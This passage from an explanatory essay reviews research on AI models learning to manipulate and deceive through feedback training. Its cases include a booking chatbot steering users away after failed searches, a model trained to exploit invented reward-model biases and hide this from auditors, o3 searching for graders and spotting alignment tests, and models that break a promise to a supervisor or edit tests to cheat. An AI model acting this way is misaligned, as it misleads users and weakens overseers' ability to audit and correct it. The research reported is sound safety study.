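The researchers tried to prevent harmful behaviour by mixing standard safety data, including HH-RLHF, into every round of training. Even when this made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce such behaviour in therapy-talk. But it improved the models' scores on the public sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have trusted the models more without good reason. The safety data probably contained few conversations like those with gameable users, and so taught the model little about how to treat them.

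The researchers also used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a simple question about harm, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. In a fourth version, they used the removed replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was consistently best.

In booking assistance, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. One user wanted to fly to Bali and had mentioned worrying about monkeys at the temples. After the flight search failed, the chatbot wrote that it planned to suggest dates or destinations with fewer monkeys. Such steering is harder to detect than a lie about a booking, which the user will eventually discover.

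The judge often missed such nudges, although it had been told that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive. In therapy-talk and political-questions, it removed most of the openly harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to produce them. Apparently, training on the borderline replies that the judge let through was enough to move the chatbot towards worse ones.

### What the setup assumed

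The raters were told that a gullible gambler wanted encouragement and that therapy-talk users hated replies that refused to engage with them, so they did not have to work out how these users would react. The experiment therefore tests whether training can find and exploit a weakness that is known to exist. It doesn't show how many real people have such a weakness or how clearly their messages reveal it, and the researchers chose the 2% figure themselves.

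In the booking experiment, Williams and colleagues came close to suggesting deception to the chatbot. They told it that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one, and they told the rater that the user disliked errors. In the action-advice experiment, simulated users who took the harmful action reported enjoying it, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic.

"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" defends its use of simulated users by saying that the aim was to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to measure how common it is. Real users may reward bad answers because they enjoy validation, notice only short-term effects, can't see what the chatbot did or want to make it misbehave. The 2% result also means that manipulation can emerge even if most users don't reward bad answers. Testing on real people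 would have been expensive and, in settings like therapy-talk, hard to justify ethically.

The researchers also cite Wen and colleagues' human experiments, and argue that exploiting annotators should be harder than exploiting users. The experiments are weaker support now that Chandna and colleagues have shown how much of the reading experiment depended on missing text, and because Wen's evaluators received no answers tailored to them.

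The defence convincingly answers the objection that most users are sensible. It doesn't show whether the effect would persist in a commercial product, where users give feedback only occasionally and developers combine it with other rewards, as OpenAI did. The tests with subtle cues and identical openings make the result less dependent on obvious labels, but half of the users in those tests were gameable, rather than 2%.

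### Memory and profiles in current models

If chatbots respond to cues about the user, giving them a memory could make them more sycophantic, as OpenAI suspected. Later studies have tested this on models that were already trained, so they show how models use information about the user but can't show whether user ratings taught the models to use it that way.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations. The researchers asked 38 American students to send a chatbot their usual questions for two weeks, and the students sent 90 each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had blamed the writer. They counted a response as sycophantic if it never suggested that the writer had done something wrong.

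| Model | Sycophantic responses without context | Change with a student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

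The memory profiles summarised the conversations, so they contained less information, but they often had a larger effect. The prompt that introduced a profile also told the model to personalise its answer, which may explain part of the difference. Unrelated conversations with no information about the student also increased sycophancy, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the two models the researchers checked, sycophancy did not depend significantly on how accurately the model had judged the student's personality. Much of the increase therefore seems to be a general reaction to context or instructions, rather than adaptation to a particular student.

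The same study found better evidence that models adapt political explanations to what they infer about a user. Students rated how closely the explanations matched their own views, without being told which ones the model had written with access to their conversations. Access alone made no significant difference. But when the model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, students rated the match a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than when it had inferred nothing. Jain and colleagues tested this in only two models.

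Cues in a single message can matter more than a profile. In the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, matching profiles raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. In the baseline test, where the 14 models had no profile, they agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages that signalled little openness to disagreement, compared with 14% of those that signalled a lot. The messages were synthetic, but their cues resemble those Williams's chatbot learned to use, because both suggest which answer the user will welcome.

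Memory software can add its own bias by storing what a user believed and losing the correction. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues at the AI company Writer generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then tested models on a related question. They measured how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the answer the misconception supported.

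On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time when it could read the full conversation. The rate was 41.2% when it saw only notes, averaging 47 tokens, extracted by the commercial memory system Mem0. On science and medical questions, the rates were 1.1% and 3.5%.

With Mem0, the results depended heavily on whether the user had accepted the assistant's correction, and little on whether the assistant had objected to the misconception at all. The rate on moral questions was 42.1% when the user held firm and 6.9% when the user conceded. Correct beliefs in memory also helped models fix their own mistakes, so models seem to defer to stored opinions, right or wrong.

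*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, a median failure rate of about 97% on sycophancy tests across 18 models with stored memories. But the researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a test as failed if any of three answers was sycophantic. If the answers were independent, a model that gave a sycophantic answer 70% of the time would fail 97% of the tests. Failures fell substantially when the researchers removed the memories, so the models' ordinary sycophancy explains only part of the result.

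Pulipaka and colleagues also tried showing models only the memories that closely resembled the question. The strictest setting they report cut average sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%. But it also raised the rate at which models failed to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%, so the filter removed nearly all the benefit of memory.

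## A model taught what reward models favour

The policies in the experiments so far learned about their evaluators only through rewards. Wen's programming model learned to pass simple tests that people had not yet written, without needing any idea of a tester. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, instead trained a version of Claude Haiku on documents about what reward models score highly. They then rewarded it for acting on most of that information and checked whether it would also act on the rest.

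In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and released the trained model and its data.

### Fifty-two invented biases

The documents described 52 biases in reward models and credited their discovery to an Oxford study that doesn't exist. Real reward models have biases towards confidence and agreement, but the researchers made up this list so that they could control what the model learned. According to the documents, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish, and Python code whose variable names break the language's usual convention, and they mark down health advice that tells the user to see a doctor.

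Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama in three stages. First, the model learned to predict the documents, as it would any other text. In the second stage, it wrote six answers to each of many ordinary chat prompts. For four of them, a system prompt told it to maximise its reward-model score without mentioning that it was doing so. An AI judge then counted the biases that each answer had a chance to exploit and did exploit, and that count was the reward. The researchers paired the best two answers with the worst two and trained the model on the pairs by direct preference optimisation. (Marks's team had used imitation of example answers, followed by reinforcement learning.)

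The third stage taught the model to hide what it was doing. This matched another bias on the list: reward models give very low scores to answers that admit that flaws in RLHF may have shaped a model's behaviour.

The researchers held out five of the 51 biases used in the second stage. The model had read about these five, but the researchers removed every example in which the judge saw one being used or a chance to use it. Training therefore rewarded the use of only 46 biases.

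To test the result, Claude wrote 100 questions for each of ten biases, five rewarded and five held back. Each question was one where the bias would be obviously out of place. For example, a request for a French onion soup recipe tested the bias towards chocolate. After the second stage, Llama exploited both groups of biases more often than it had after reading the documents alone, and it continued to do so after learning to conceal this. The original Haiku model had also exploited its held-back biases.

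The model had apparently learned something closer to "do what reward models like", and could apply it to any preference it knew about. Learning 46 separate habits wouldn't explain why it took up five more. Shapira and colleagues' formula doesn't predict the extra five either, because it describes how training changes behaviour on prompts scored by the reward.

The model did need to know about the preference, though. The documents had described the held-back biases in as much detail as the others, so the model only had to recall them. The experiment shows that rewarding some known exploits can lead a model to use other known exploits. It didn't test whether a model could work out for itself what a reward model would overlook, which would be more worrying.

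The training method also affected how far the behaviour spread. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama to imitate only the high-reward answers, it used the rewarded biases more than it had after training on the documents alone, but the held-back ones less. They suspect that their filter missed some examples where a held-back bias could have applied and the answer didn't use it. Imitating those answers would teach the model to leave the bias out, whereas preference training wouldn't, because it learns from the difference between two answers and neither used the bias. They didn't test this explanation, but the result shows that a model that knows an evaluator's weaknesses and is rewarded for exploiting some of them doesn't always learn to exploit the rest.

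### Evidence for a general idea of reward models

The model might instead have learned to behave in whatever odd ways the documents described, whether or not those were tied to reward models. To test this, the researchers showed the model several news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, such as for bullet points or certain words. They then asked about one of the other articles and checked whether the answer followed the preference. In some versions the preference belonged to a reward model, and in others to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician.

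In the original Haiku model, the gap between following reward models' preferences and following other people's widened by 11 percentage points over training. So Haiku had become somewhat more responsive to reward models' preferences in particular, including ones that weren't in its training documents. In Llama, the gap grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals mostly overlapped. Llama's success with the held-back biases is therefore weaker evidence for a general concept than it first appears.

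Sheshadri and colleagues also looked inside Llama with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's internal numbers as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. From the 20 most active features, they picked out one that responded when the model put a country's population in brackets, wrote needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote. These habits have little in common except that the documents listed them all as things reward models rate highly. The feature also responded to the documents themselves.

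This suggests that the model had linked the biases internally, but the evidence is correlational. The researchers did not report whether suppressing the feature stops the behaviour. In the original Llama, the feature responds mostly to technical text, including chemistry and machine learning, so it isn't a dedicated "reward model" feature.

Before the concealment stage, Llama could also put what it had learned into words. When a user asked why it had given odds alongside a percentage, it attributed this to biases in the reward models used to train it, cited the invented study, and added that these biases don't reflect what people want. A model trained on the documents could repeat them whether or not they guided its behaviour, so the answer shows only that Llama had learned their content.

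### Four teams look for the objective

Marks and colleagues had four teams try to find out what was wrong with their model. According to Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches*, a company blog post, three teams had the model's weights and training data, and the fourth could only send it prompts. The three with full access found the hidden objective by discovering the documents about reward models, using sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the objective, and searches of the training data. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) note in *Diff Mining* that some auditors failed even after tens of hours of work.

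When Marks's team asked the original model to continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% of samples revealed something about the biases. When they had it write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2% did. Neither approach worked on the Llama version once it had learned to conceal them.

Researchers have since tried to audit models with fewer resources. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an AI investigator that solved the same exercise 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Kocher and colleagues compared the scores that models give to possible next words before and after training. In models with hidden biases, making this comparison in one pass over unrelated text revealed words connected with about a third of the biases.

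The training data was helpful in this audit because somebody had written the exploits down. It would be less helpful in an audit of ordinary RLHF. In the loan example, the raters' shared mistake appears only as a pattern in their choices, and an auditor who couldn't check the arithmetic would miss it too.

### What was built on purpose

The researchers deliberately trained this behaviour. They supplied the list of weaknesses, wrote a prompt telling the model to exploit them, and rewarded it when it did. In the Llama version, the reward during preference training was a count of exploited biases, not a reward model's score. The experiment therefore shows what a model can do with an explicit concept of its evaluator, but not how often models acquire one.

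It also involved no human evaluators. Most people would dislike chocolate in onion soup, so the model's success with these biases is weak evidence that a similar model could mislead people. The model had a concept of reward models in general and did not adapt to a particular person.

### Graders in ordinary training

Evidence from less artificial training comes mainly from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In March 2026, OpenAI researchers Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya published *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or monitoring outside the task as described. They examined part of o3's reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training, and read the reasoning the model wrote before answering.

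Metagaming became more common in tests of both alignment and ability. On alignment tests, the model explicitly remarked that the situation looked like an alignment test in 20.6% of samples, up from 2%, though o3's training had included no such tests. The model also searched its files for a grader more often. In one test, metagaming increased while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

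Several findings count against a more alarming reading. The researchers saw no sign of the openly malicious persona that others have found in models trained to cheat, and successful reward hacking stayed very low throughout this part of training. In real use, they confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. These are minimum figures, because they counted only cases that a monitor had flagged and a person had checked.

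Later training sometimes removed the reasoning. In a test that tempts a model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% by release, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The released o3 also scored lower than its training versions in *A Toy Environment for Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, probably because of later safety training. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about graders or only stopped writing about them.

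### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Written reasoning can be a poor guide to what drives behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed the model's beliefs and watched what it did. The team, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, used documents much as Marks and colleagues had. They trained two copies of the same model on two sets of documents with opposite claims. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while the company's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished at any cost.

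Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version of o3 from its capabilities training. Each version had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader wants completion | Broke the promise: grader wants honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
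| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of the first rate minus the log-odds of the second. The researchers use this measure for their other tests because it allows fairer comparisons between behaviours that start out rare and ones that start out common.

The late version broke the promise about as often before it read any documents as it did after being told that the grader wanted completion. Most of the change therefore came from the documents claiming that the grader wanted honesty and the leadership didn't. A belief about graders can make a model behave better, but its good behaviour then depends on the belief.

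The team used opposing preferences because a model that learns only that graders like a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. The team also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because models may recognise that as a test and act accordingly.

Across 14 coding tests with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the grader's average advantage over other authorities again grew during training. The balance between users, leadership and EU law changed much less, so it is unlikely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents. However, the evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main tests, and all the evidence comes from one training run. A negative result would also be hard to interpret, because models don't always recall implanted facts when they work on a task.

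Another comparison is closer to the held-back biases. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues gave these models documents about coding style that mentioned no such exploit. Learning to cheat had made both models more responsive to other things a grader might want. Beliefs about the grader shifted gpt-oss-120b's choice of style by 86 percentage points, up from 33 before Redwood's training, and Kimi K2.5's by 15 points, up from 2.

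Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's reports on its own models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal numbers found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, suppressing an internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is better evidence that the model was using the representation than a correlation would be.

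### Reflexes and pursuit of reward

A 2026 essay, *Models May Behave Differently in Graded Episodes*, argues that a model can show much of the bad behaviour seen in everyday use without having any concept of a grader. It distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". The essay reports that Claude Opus overstates its success even after agreeing that the user dislikes this. A model trying to please the user, or to please even a careless judge of the user's satisfaction, should stop once it knows this, whereas a habit left over from training would persist.

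One of the metagaming study's researchers replied that models do adapt to what they believe a grader wants, citing the experiments with documents. The essay's author accepted this and said the essay's claim was about behaviours that appear only in some contexts. On that reading the two views are compatible, since a model may pursue a grader's approval in coding tasks that resemble its training and fall back on fixed habits in conversation.

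Another reader suggested that aiming at the grader works when a model can easily guess what the grader checks. If the grading combines many criteria and the prompts resemble real use, doing what the user wants may be the easiest way to score well. None of these experiments varied the grader in that way, and the graders in the o3 documents were automatic systems for scoring code. Nobody seems to have tried the same method with documents about what human raters reward.
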